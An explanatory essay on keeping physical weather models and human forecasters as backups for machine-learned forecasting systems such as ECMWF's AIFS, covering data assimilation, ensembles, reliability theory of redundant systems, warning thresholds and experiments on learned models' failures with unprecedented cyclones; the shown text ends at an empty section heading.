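# Physical models and human forecasters as failsafes for AI forecasting and warning systems

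## How physical and learned forecasts are made, and what a failsafe means here

A weather forecast is a calculation of how the atmosphere will change from its present state. For decades, the large forecasting centres all made this calculation with a physical model, a computer program that solves equations of physics for moving air. Meteorologists also call this method numerical weather prediction. In the past few years, learned models have come into daily use as well. A learned model uses rules that machine learning has fitted to past weather, and has no equations of motion written into it. Services that warn of floods and other hazards have begun to use learned models too.

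Most services that now issue learned forecasts still run their physical models and employ forecasters who review the output before a warning goes out. The physical model and the forecaster form a second line of defence, whether or not anyone designed them as one. The errors they can catch depend on how each forecast is made, because the two kinds of model share more components than their different methods suggest.

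Much of the evidence comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that serves 35 member and co-operating states. Its physical system is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The single high-resolution run of the IFS was called HRES until ECMWF dropped the name in May 2026, and the name still appears in older comparisons. ECMWF's learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), became fully operational in February 2025.

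### From observations to a starting state

Before any model can run a forecast from noon Universal Time (UTC), a forecasting centre needs values for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at noon over the whole globe, including deserts and oceans. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) puts ECMWF's daily intake at around 800 million observations. About 60 million reach the IFS after quality control, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments. These observations still leave gaps, and satellites measure radiation, from which the centre has to work out temperature and humidity.

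Data assimilation combines new observations with a short earlier forecast, which fills the gaps between them. Meteorologists call the resulting estimate of the present state the analysis. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* describes an analysis for noon. The six-hour forecast that began at 06 UTC serves as a first guess, and the noon observations are then used to correct it, with an allowance for the errors in both.

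For a single thermometer, the correction is simple arithmetic. Suppose the first guess is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and the thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. The thermometer's error is this large because it stands in one valley, while the model's figure is an average over a whole grid square. The correction closes 1²/(1² + 2²), or one fifth, of the 2-degree gap, so the analysis is 10.4 °C.

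ECMWF uses four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, for the whole atmosphere. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation, the method repeatedly adjusts the starting state of a short forecast to bring the forecast closer to the observations in space and time, while keeping the adjustments consistent with physical laws. The resulting estimate of the present, called the analysis, therefore combines measurements with the physical model's earlier forecast.

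The system rejects readings that contradict the first guess. This removes faulty data, but in extreme weather it can also remove good data. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* gives the example of buoy readings rejected near a hurricane.

A centre makes a reanalysis, a record of past weather without gaps, by running one fixed assimilation system over decades of old observations. The usual one is ECMWF's ERA5, which goes back to 1940 on a grid of about 31 km. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most of the learned weather models now available were trained on ERA5.

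### Two ways to step the weather forward

From the noon analysis, the physical model and the learned model go separate ways.

ECMWF has treated the atmosphere since its first forecasts in 1979 as a compressible fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equation (Newton's laws of motion applied to a fluid) and the laws of heat. The IFS divides that fluid into a grid, at present about 9 km across with 137 levels. Some of its equations state a relation that holds at any one moment, such as that between pressure, density, temperature and height. Others give a rate of change, for wind, surface pressure, temperature and water vapour. The computer works out the rates, moves everything forward by a few minutes, and starts again from the result. In its barest form:

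new state = present state + rate of change × time step

The real scheme is more elaborate, so that it can take longer steps without becoming unstable.

Clouds, turbulence and most thunderstorms are smaller than a grid square, so a physical model cannot simulate them individually. Instead, it uses formulas for their average effect, a method called parameterisation, which ECMWF's *Model structure* describes as a statistical treatment. A physical model can therefore have systematic errors of its own, for example in rainfall, even though it is based on known physical laws.

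AIFS does the job in jumps of six hours. It takes in two states of the atmosphere, the present one and the one from six hours earlier, and puts out a third:

state in 6 hours = f(state now, state 6 hours ago)

Here f is a neural network, a long chain of simple operations with adjustable numbers called weights. To forecast further ahead, AIFS feeds its output back in as input, and forty rounds of this make a ten-day forecast.

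*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF sets the weights. In the first phase, the network receives pairs of states from ERA5 for the years 1979 to 2022 and predicts the state six hours later. The training procedure adjusts the weights 260,000 times to reduce the mean squared difference between the prediction and the ERA5 state for that hour. In the second phase, the network continues from its own predictions, at first for six hours and eventually for 72, and the procedure compares the results with ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. Training takes about three days. The trained network produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

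This procedure does not guarantee physically possible output. An earlier version of AIFS produced negative rainfall, and in places it produced more rain from convection (the rising air that makes showers and thunderstorms) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both problems with a final layer in the network that sets negative rain to zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the total. They did not impose conservation of mass or energy.

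### What a learned model takes from the physical system

*Machine learning and physics in weather forecasting* records a conversation between Alan Thorpe, a former head of ECMWF, and Florian Pappenberger, who now leads the centre. Thorpe points out that current learned forecasts require state-of-the-art physical models. Their training data come from a reanalysis, which a physical model helped to make, and their starting state comes from the physical system's analysis of the day. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, relies on physical models in a similar way. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* explains that the agency fine-tuned a learned model from Google DeepMind on data from its own assimilation system and starts the model from its physical forecasting system.

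So the learned and physical forecasts are separate only in the middle of the chain. If the noon analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, both models start with that error, and comparing their forecasts may not reveal it.

The dependence also ties a learned model to one version of the analysis. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a paper on forecasts several weeks ahead, notes that ERA5 uses a much older version of the IFS and a coarser grid than today's operational analysis. A model trained on ERA5 and started from the operational analysis therefore receives inputs that differ systematically from its training data. ECMWF had to retrain AIFS for this reason when the analysis changed in May 2026 (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*).

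ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an exception, a prototype learned model called AI-DOP that neither starts from an analysis nor trains on a reanalysis. It processes the last 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and forecasts from there. If models of this type become operational, a centre could have two forecasts based on separate estimates of current conditions. The forecasts would still not be fully independent, because AI-DOP gets its observations from the same collection and processing system that supplies 4D-Var.

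### Single forecasts, ensembles and probabilities

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a slight change in the starting state can lead to a very different forecast some days later. A single run can't show whether today's forecast is that sensitive, so centres run an ensemble of many forecasts for the same time with small variations. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes a physical ensemble of 50 members with altered starting states and model physics, plus one unaltered control run, formerly called HRES.

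Forecasters calculate the probability of an event by counting the ensemble members in which it happens. If 20 of 50 members have more than 50 mm of rain in a valley on Thursday, the chance is 40%. Such forecasts are reliable if the event happens on 40% of the occasions when they give it a 40% chance. For a combined event, forecasters have to count the members again, because the separate probabilities aren't enough to calculate the combined one. If 40% of members have rain in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, the chance of rain at some time in the day could be anything from 40% to 60%, depending on how many members have rain both times.

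The learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, varies its forecasts differently. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, its altered starting states derive from those of the physical ensemble, and the network also receives random noise at each run, which it has been trained to turn into plausible differences in the weather.

Forecasters treat close agreement among the members as a reason for confidence, which is sound up to a point. ECMWF describes its ensemble as exploring the "currently understood range of uncertainty". An error that nobody has understood, or that all members share, does not widen the spread, so fifty-one runs of one model can agree and still be wrong. A different model is a better check on such errors than more runs of the same model.

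### From model output to a public warning

Raw model output then goes through post-processing, a statistical correction based on the model's past errors. One example is ecPoint, which ECMWF uses to correct rainfall forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026), the centre recalibrates ecPoint with each new version of the IFS because a change in the model's physics can change the character of its rain. A correction fitted to one model does not carry over to another, so a service that wants to switch models in an emergency needs a correction ready for each.

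Flood forecasting adds another model to the chain. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) presents a learned model of river flow that takes weather forecasts as part of its input, so an error in the rainfall forecast can cause an error in the river flow forecast.

Forecasters then review the model's results. According to ECMWF's guide, they should question results from many sources rather than simply follow the model, judge the uncertainty, consider how good the data were, and avoid sudden U-turns in their advice if they can. In most countries, the national weather service then decides whether to issue a warning, usually by judging whether a harmful event is likely enough that people should act. In *Forecasting the Future*, a World Meteorological Organization article, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) think some routine forecasts may become fully automatic but expect human experts to keep checking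 warnings on which lives depend.

### Why "legacy" is the wrong word

Physical models are still under active development. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF brought a new version of the IFS into operation, with a new ocean and sea-ice model and a revised treatment of heavy showers (ECMWF, 2026). In the same upgrade, it stopped running the several learned models that outside developers had built. A new reanalysis, ERA6, is in production, and ECMWF expects to publish the first part towards the end of 2027.

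In November 2026, the US National Weather Service introduced a new physical model for North America, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System. CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026) describes it as a replacement for a patchwork of ageing regional systems. *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model* (Wulfeck, 2026) reports the retirement of one of them, the North American Mesoscale model, which had been in use since about 2005. In this case, another physical model replaced the retired one.

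As the physical model improves, it becomes a better backup, but its record from five years ago is a poor guide to how it would perform today.

### Parallel running, blending and fallback

A service with two models can use them in quite different ways, and people often lump these together as "keeping a backup".

Parallel running means that both systems run on the same cases at the same time and both outputs are available. ECMWF has run its physical ensemble and AIFS ENS in parallel since July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Forecasters can see where the two disagree, but the arrangement doesn't specify what they should do about it.

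Blending combines learned and physical forecasts into one. NOAA, for example, pools 31 learned members and 31 physical members into a single ensemble of 62. This can improve the forecast on average, since errors of different kinds partly cancel, but it can also hide a disagreement. If all 31 physical members predict a violent storm and none of the learned ones do, the pooled chance is 50%, the same as if half of each group predicted it. A reader who sees only the pooled figure can't distinguish the two cases. A hybrid system combines the methods more closely by using learned and physical parts within one forecast, for example by replacing the IFS's radiation calculation with a neural network. The two parts then no longer produce separate forecasts to compare.

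A fallback is a system that takes over when the main one fails or its users stop trusting it. It needs everything that parallel running needs, plus a rule for when to switch. The IFS can carry on alone if AIFS fails, but if the whole of the IFS fails, AIFS soon has no fresh analysis to start from, unless it can take one from another centre.

### Why a warning has no safe default

Engineers call a device fail-safe if its failure leaves it in a harmless state. For example, a train's air brakes clamp on and stop the train when the pressure drops. The train is delayed, but nobody is hurt, and the railway has time to find the fault.

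A warning service has no safe state equivalent to a stopped train, because a storm will arrive whether or not the service issues a warning. Issuing no warning risks a miss (an event without a warning), while warning whenever in doubt risks a false alarm (a warning without an event). False alarms cause hospital evacuations and road closures, and may make people slower to move the next time.

Some invented figures show why neither silence nor a permanent alarm works as a fixed rule when a forecast fails. Suppose an unannounced flood costs a town 50 units, a warning prevents all of that loss, and each warning costs 1 unit in closed shops and lost work. A warning is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 in 50, or 2%. If the town knows only that floods come on one day in a thousand, silence costs 0.05 units a day on average and a permanent alarm costs 1. Silence has the lower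 average cost because floods are rare, though the town still loses the full 50 units on the day of a flood. After a month of rain, with the river already high, the chance of a flood might be 5% a day, and the alarm becomes the better choice. The right default therefore depends on the state of the weather, which the town was relying on the failed forecast to predict.

The service could leave its last forecast in place, which works for some hours, until that forecast is out of date. It could announce that its system is down, which is useful if people have another source to turn to. The town needs another forecast good enough to act on, or a person who can make one.

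A failsafe also needs a way to detect that the first forecast has failed. A crashed computer is easy to notice, but a forecast can arrive on time, look like ordinary weather and still be wrong. Such a forecast does not trigger a switch to the backup, so someone has to find a reason to doubt it before the event.

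## What reliability theory says about two systems and one warning

Suppose a weather service runs a learned model and a physical model, each of which misses 1 severe storm in 100, and warns the public whenever either model predicts a storm. A storm then arrives without a warning only if both models miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of this is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundredth of the chance with either model alone.

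This result holds only if the two failures are independent, meaning that knowing one has happened does not change the chance of the other. Engineers can often defend this assumption for hardware that wears out. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider it reasonable for electronic parts in separate housings, with separate power supplies and good shielding. Forecast models, which don't wear out, miss storms because of a flaw in the model, bad input or an unusual storm, and any of these can affect both models at once.

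### One fault that reaches both systems

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or condition makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

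An obvious candidate for a shared fault is the analysis from which both weather models start. Suppose a bad analysis makes both models miss 1 storm in 500, and their other misses are independent. Each model still misses 1 storm in 100 overall, but both now miss the same storm about 1 time in 480. The shared fault causes nearly all of these double misses. Improving either model would hardly change their rate, which can't fall below 1 in 500 until someone improves the analysis.

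### Why separate systems still fail together

Two systems with no shared part can also fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities suggests. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In this method, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and a computer takes the majority answer.

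Their proof rests on a quantity that later writers call the difficulty of a case. Translated to forecasting, imagine all the models that competent developers might have built for the job. The difficulty of a particular storm, written θ, is the share of those models that would miss it. If a service picks two models separately from this population, the chance that both miss that particular storm is θ × θ. Averaging over all storms gives

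P(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two systems failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from storm to storm, and it is never negative. It is zero, as independence requires, only if every storm is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of a service's storms are easy, with a miss probability of 0.001 for each model, and 10% are hard, with a miss probability of 0.091. The average miss probability is still 1%, since 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01. The average of the squares is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 0.00083. Both models miss the same storm about once in 1,200 storms, roughly eight times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

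The models don't influence each other in this example, but a miss by one is evidence that the storm was hard, because hard storms account for 91% of all misses. The other model therefore misses about 8% of the storms that the first one misses, not 1%.

Shared failures remain a problem even when each program rarely fails. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example with programs that fail on average 2 times in 10,000, using a spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable. A majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen programs with their spread of difficulty.

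Adding systems can make a majority vote less reliable. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to vote for the wrong answer on that input. This could happen during a record-breaking storm to a service that collects many learned weather models, if models trained on the same reanalysis tend to miss the same events.

### What a different method can add

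So far both systems have come from one population, which is closer to the case of two learned models than to that of a learned model with a physical backup. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to systems built by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty for each storm, and the formula becomes

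P(both miss) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if storms that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B. It is negative if A's hard storms tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

The same invented service shows how much it matters whether the same storms are hard for both methods. A tenth of storms are still hard for each method, with the same miss probabilities as before, and only the overlap between the two hard groups varies.

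| Share of A's hard storms that are also hard for B | Both miss |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,200 |
| Half | 1 in 2,400 |
| One tenth (what chance alone would give) | 1 in 10,000 |
| None | 1 in 53,000 |

Each model misses 1% of storms in every row. Halving the overlap between their misses only halves the number of storms that both models miss, and large gains require almost no overlap.

This arithmetic is the best theoretical argument for keeping a physical model as the backup, since physical models work so differently from learned ones. The backup need not be as good as the main system. If a physical model missed 3% of storms, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, both systems would miss only 1 storm in 3,300. With a second learned model that missed only 1% but had the same weaknesses as the first, both would miss 1 in 1,200. The two arrangements would be equal if the physical model missed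 8% of storms. Above that rate, its different method would no longer make up for its extra misses. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the same trade-off for software.

They considered negative covariance, the most attractive row of the table, possible in theory but saw no way to justify assuming it for a real application. A difference in method is not enough by itself. Aircraft designers, for example, install instruments based on different physical principles so that one cause is less likely to disable them all. That protects against failing sensors, but the people who design the processing behind each instrument may still find the same situations difficult. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended this kind of analysis beyond software.

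Two systems can also become more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing and correcting each version of a program makes the versions more reliable but may also make their remaining failures more alike. Something similar could happen at a forecasting centre that tuned its physical model and its learned model against the same list of famous storms.

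### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference books but were told not to discuss the project with one another.

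Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The cases were different for each program, so that a shared set of tests wouldn't filter out mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases. For each case, they compared a program's 241 results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

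The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 7 cases in 10,000, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 125 cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

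About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Contact between classmates is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both universities, 3,000 miles apart.

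Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually, the testing was inadequate and the task was too small to allow much variety. They thought a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

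In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson wrote that counting identical faults was irrelevant because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as many did in their experiment. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six programs and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, had not tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA team had tested this with 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended. That experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, led to the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in it.

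The reply is convincing on independence. The objection about size is stronger, because the programs had at most about a thousand lines and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

Redundancy did help. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues point out that these averages hide variation, and that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A service that has one particular pair of models therefore can't infer its risk from the average for all pairs.

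Forecast errors also differ from programming errors because some storms are hard to forecast however careful the developers are, either because the atmosphere is chaotic or because observations are missing. Difficulty therefore probably varies more among storms than among radar cases, which would raise the number of storms that both systems miss.

Cost kept such experiments small for decades. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have now made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and people have started experimenting again. Nobody can measure how difficult a case is for ordinary software, because that would take many separately written programs. With learned weather models, a forecasting centre could train the same network 50 times from different random starting weights, run all 50 on the same past storms, and count how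 many miss each one. The counts would give an estimate of θ for that network design and training record. They would not show which storms physical models tend to miss, so the centre would need a comparable set of physical models to estimate the covariance.

### The price in false alarms

The double-miss figures above assume that the service warns if either model predicts a storm. In reliability theory, this arrangement comes from equipment such as nuclear shutdown systems, in which either of two channels can stop the reactor. The formulas cover only failures to act. A weather service also has to count false alarms, and the either-model rule produces more of them than one model alone would.

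Suppose each model misses 1% of storms and also predicts a storm on 5% of the days without one. Over 10,000 days with 100 storms, and with all errors independent, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Storms missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one model only | 1 | 495 |
| Warn if either model predicts a storm | 0.01 | 965 |
| Warn only if both do | 2 | 25 |

Under a fixed rule, the second model can thus either prevent about one miss but add 470 false alarms, or prevent 470 false alarms but add one miss. Hard storms change these figures only slightly. With the difficulty values used earlier, the either-model rule misses 0.08 storms and the both-models rule misses 1.9. If the models also tend to raise false alarms on the same days, the either-model rule produces fewer than 965 false alarms and the both-models rule produces more than 25.

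Most services follow neither rule automatically, because a forecaster looks at both results and decides. Suppose the forecaster picks the right model half the time when the two disagree. On stormy days, half the disagreements then end in a miss, and adding the days when both models miss brings the total back to 1%. False alarms stay at 5% for the same reason, so the service does no better with two models than with one. To reduce both misses and false alarms, it needs some way of telling which model is right on the day.

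### When a probability is high enough to act on

The choice between the two warning rules depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost. The cost–loss rule puts this in one line. Let C be the cost of acting on a warning and L the loss that acting would prevent if the storm came. Acting costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the storm. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever

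p > C / L

The flood-prone town's 2% threshold comes from dividing the cost of acting, 1, by the preventable loss, 50. The threshold depends on the user, so the same forecast can justify action by a hospital but not by a market trader. If repeated false alarms lead half the town to ignore warnings, a warning prevents only half the loss, and the town's threshold rises to 4%.

The rule also applies when the models disagree. In the example above, exactly one model predicts a storm on about 942 of the 10,000 days, and a storm comes on 2 of them. The probability of a storm on such a day is about 0.2%, well below the town's threshold. When both models predict a storm, the probability is 80%, so the town should follow the both-models rule and ignore a lone prediction. A hospital that would lose a thousand times the cost of its precautions has a threshold of 0.1%, so it should follow the either-model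 rule.

Neither rule is right in all conditions. Suppose storms come on 10% of days in a certain season instead of 1%, and the models' error rates are unchanged. When only one model predicts a storm, the chance of a storm is then 2.3%, and the town should act on the prediction. A service that calculates the probability each day will do better than one with a fixed voting rule.

To do this calculation, the service needs reliable probabilities and must know how often each model misses and how often both miss together. Those numbers are very hard to obtain for severe storms.

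### Why testing cannot settle the rare cases

A model that has caught all of the last 30 severe storms may still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of a perfect record over n storms is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

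By the same rule, a service needs 300 storms without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%, and 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. In a region with three such storms a year, that would take 100 years for the first standard and 10,000 years for the second. Higher confidence requires even more cases. Littlewood and colleagues say that 4,600 cases without a failure are needed for 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

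Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different route. They asked what an observer should believe about a system after watching it run without failure for a time t₀, if the observer had almost no opinion beforehand. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten is therefore only one half. To be much more confident, the observer must have had strong reasons before the test began. In one of their examples, someone who has run a thousand-hour test and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to have believed that figure from the start.

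Prior confidence of this kind can have a sound basis. Littlewood and Strigini point out that in other branches of engineering it comes partly from a well-understood theory of how the product behaves. Physical weather models have some support of this kind, because the laws of motion hold in a record-breaking storm as they do on a calm day. Their parameterisations of clouds and turbulence have less. Confidence in a learned model has to rest more heavily on its record.

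Joint failures are rarer than single failures, so they are even harder to measure. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred-year test would probably record no joint failures. The testers might then conclude that the versions fail independently, and so underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about a thousand.

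The two storm models present the same difficulty. If both miss the same storm once in every 1,200 storms, the chance of seeing no double miss in 100 storms is 92%. If the rate is once in 10,000, the chance is 99%. A record of 100 storms without a double miss therefore hardly helps to distinguish the two rates, and ruling out the higher one would take about 3,600 such storms. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence but can never prove it for a very reliable system.

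Forecasters have plenty of data on ordinary days and can easily calculate whether the two models' daily errors tend to coincide. But in the Eckhardt–Lee formula, most double misses come from storms that are hard to forecast, and errors that look unrelated in mild weather may coincide in a hurricane. Pooling storms from around the world gives a larger sample, though a miss rate for Pacific typhoons may not apply to Alpine floods.

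Updates shorten the record further. Littlewood and colleagues say that the conservative course after correcting a program is to treat it as new and count only the time since the change. A forecasting centre that upgrades its models every year or so would then never accumulate more than a handful of severe storms in a single region for any one version.

The natural way to test each new version is to run it on past storms. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. They wrote that they had never meant to set a fixed limit on what testing could show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. But as the number of test cases grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test is trustworthy. For a learned weather model, the first doubt is about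 the choice of storms, because a test of AIFS on storms from its training years would use cases whose outcomes had already helped to set its weights.

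## Experiments that test learned models outside their training data

To test whether a learned model can forecast violent storms from what it has learned about weaker ones, some researchers have excluded all violent storms from its training data, not just those used for testing. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this for the strongest hurricanes and typhoons in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They call such a storm a gray swan, meaning one that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain nothing like it.

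Studies comparing forecasts of actual record-breaking weather disagree. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that ECMWF's HRES outperformed learned models, while *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the opposite for heat. The second paper adds that retraining a model without extremes can show how much its forecasts of extremes depend on similar events in the training data.

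### Training without strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an early learned model that, like AIFS, forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. It was the first model of its kind that outsiders could train, and it takes much less compute to train than its successors. The team made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
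| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Every global state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly means every state with a Category 3–5 cyclone |
| Rand | As many states as in noTC, chosen at random from those without such cyclones |
| noWP | States with such a cyclone in the western Pacific |
| noNA | States with such a cyclone in the North Atlantic |

The noTC set omits a quarter of the record. The Rand set omits just as much but keeps all the strong cyclones, so comparing the two separates the effect of missing cyclones from the effect of having less data. The researchers trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

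Sun and colleagues tested the networks on the 20 Category 5 cyclones in ERA5 between 2018 and 2023. They defined the categories by central pressure, since lower pressure goes with stronger winds, and counted a cyclone as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states, which gives 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

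Hurricane Lee in 2023 was one of the 20. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the Full and Rand networks showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every noTC forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the noTC networks deepened it for about a day and then nearly stopped. When it began a day after the crossing, the starting state already contained a stronger tropical cyclone than any in the training data, and the networks weakened it. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

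Ordinary verification would not have exposed the problem. The noTC networks forecast global weather, weak cyclones and the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the Full networks did. All 255 forecasts for Lee put its intensity well below Category 5, so agreement within the ensemble would have misled a forecaster who took it as a reason for confidence.

### Strong storms from another ocean

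The noTC networks' training data included many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these didn't help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the storms work. A tropical cyclone runs on heat from condensing water vapour and has its strongest winds near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes grow from temperature contrasts between air masses and can have very low pressure but quite light winds.

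Training on strong cyclones from a different ocean helped. The noWP and noNA networks forecast strengthening for every test storm in the ocean whose strong cyclones were left out of their training, and forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. The noWP networks did about as well as the Full ones on 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms. The western Pacific was the harder test because it had about half of the cyclones missing from noTC, while the North Atlantic had only 9%. In a later summary of the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report similar behaviour in other learned models, which can forecast extreme rain in a region that has never had it if such rain is common elsewhere.

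A local record is therefore a poor guide to when a learned model becomes unreliable. AIFS trained on the years 1979 to 2022, which include Category 5 cyclones in several oceans, so the first such storm on a particular coast is probably a smaller worry than one stronger than any since 1979. The experiment is a harsher test than even that storm would be, because Sun and colleagues removed three categories of storm from the training data, whereas a new record may beat the old one by only a few hectopascals. Their design doesn't show how quickly forecasts get worse just beyond the edge of the training data, which is the more practical question.

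They expect newer models, which learn in much the same way, to fail too, but they tested only one model and one hazard. They also didn't run a physical model on the same storms, so the result is a reason to want a backup but doesn't show how good the backup would be.

Having similar storms in the training data may not be enough either. Baiman, Barnes and Mahesh (2025), in *How does an AI Weather Model Learn to Forecast Extreme Weather?*, saved a network's weights at every checkpoint during training and examined its forecasts of a set of extreme events. The network learned information about tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of very moist air), then lost it later in training. A developer who stops training when the average score is best could miss the point at which the model forecast cyclones best.

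### Pressure and wind that do not match

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast cyclones obeyed a basic physical law. Above the layer of air slowed by friction with the surface, the inward push of pressure in a cyclone roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

g × slope of the pressure surface = V²/r + f × V

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre of a cyclone at 20° north, the surface of equal pressure must rise outward by about 5 metres per kilometre.

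The cyclones in ERA5 satisfied this gradient-wind balance at all distances from the centre, but those in the FourCastNet forecasts violated it within about 200 km. The Full networks did no better on this test than the noTC ones, although they forecast storm strength far more accurately.

Broken balance would not have worked as an alarm here, because it would have flagged the good forecasts as well as the bad ones. Sun and colleagues also doubt that forcing a network to respect the balance would improve forecasts of gray swans, since the noTC networks lacked examples of strong cyclones. They think it more promising to generate artificial cyclones with physical models and add them to the training data, which would make the learned model depend on the physical one in yet another way.

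### A proposal to withhold famous extremes

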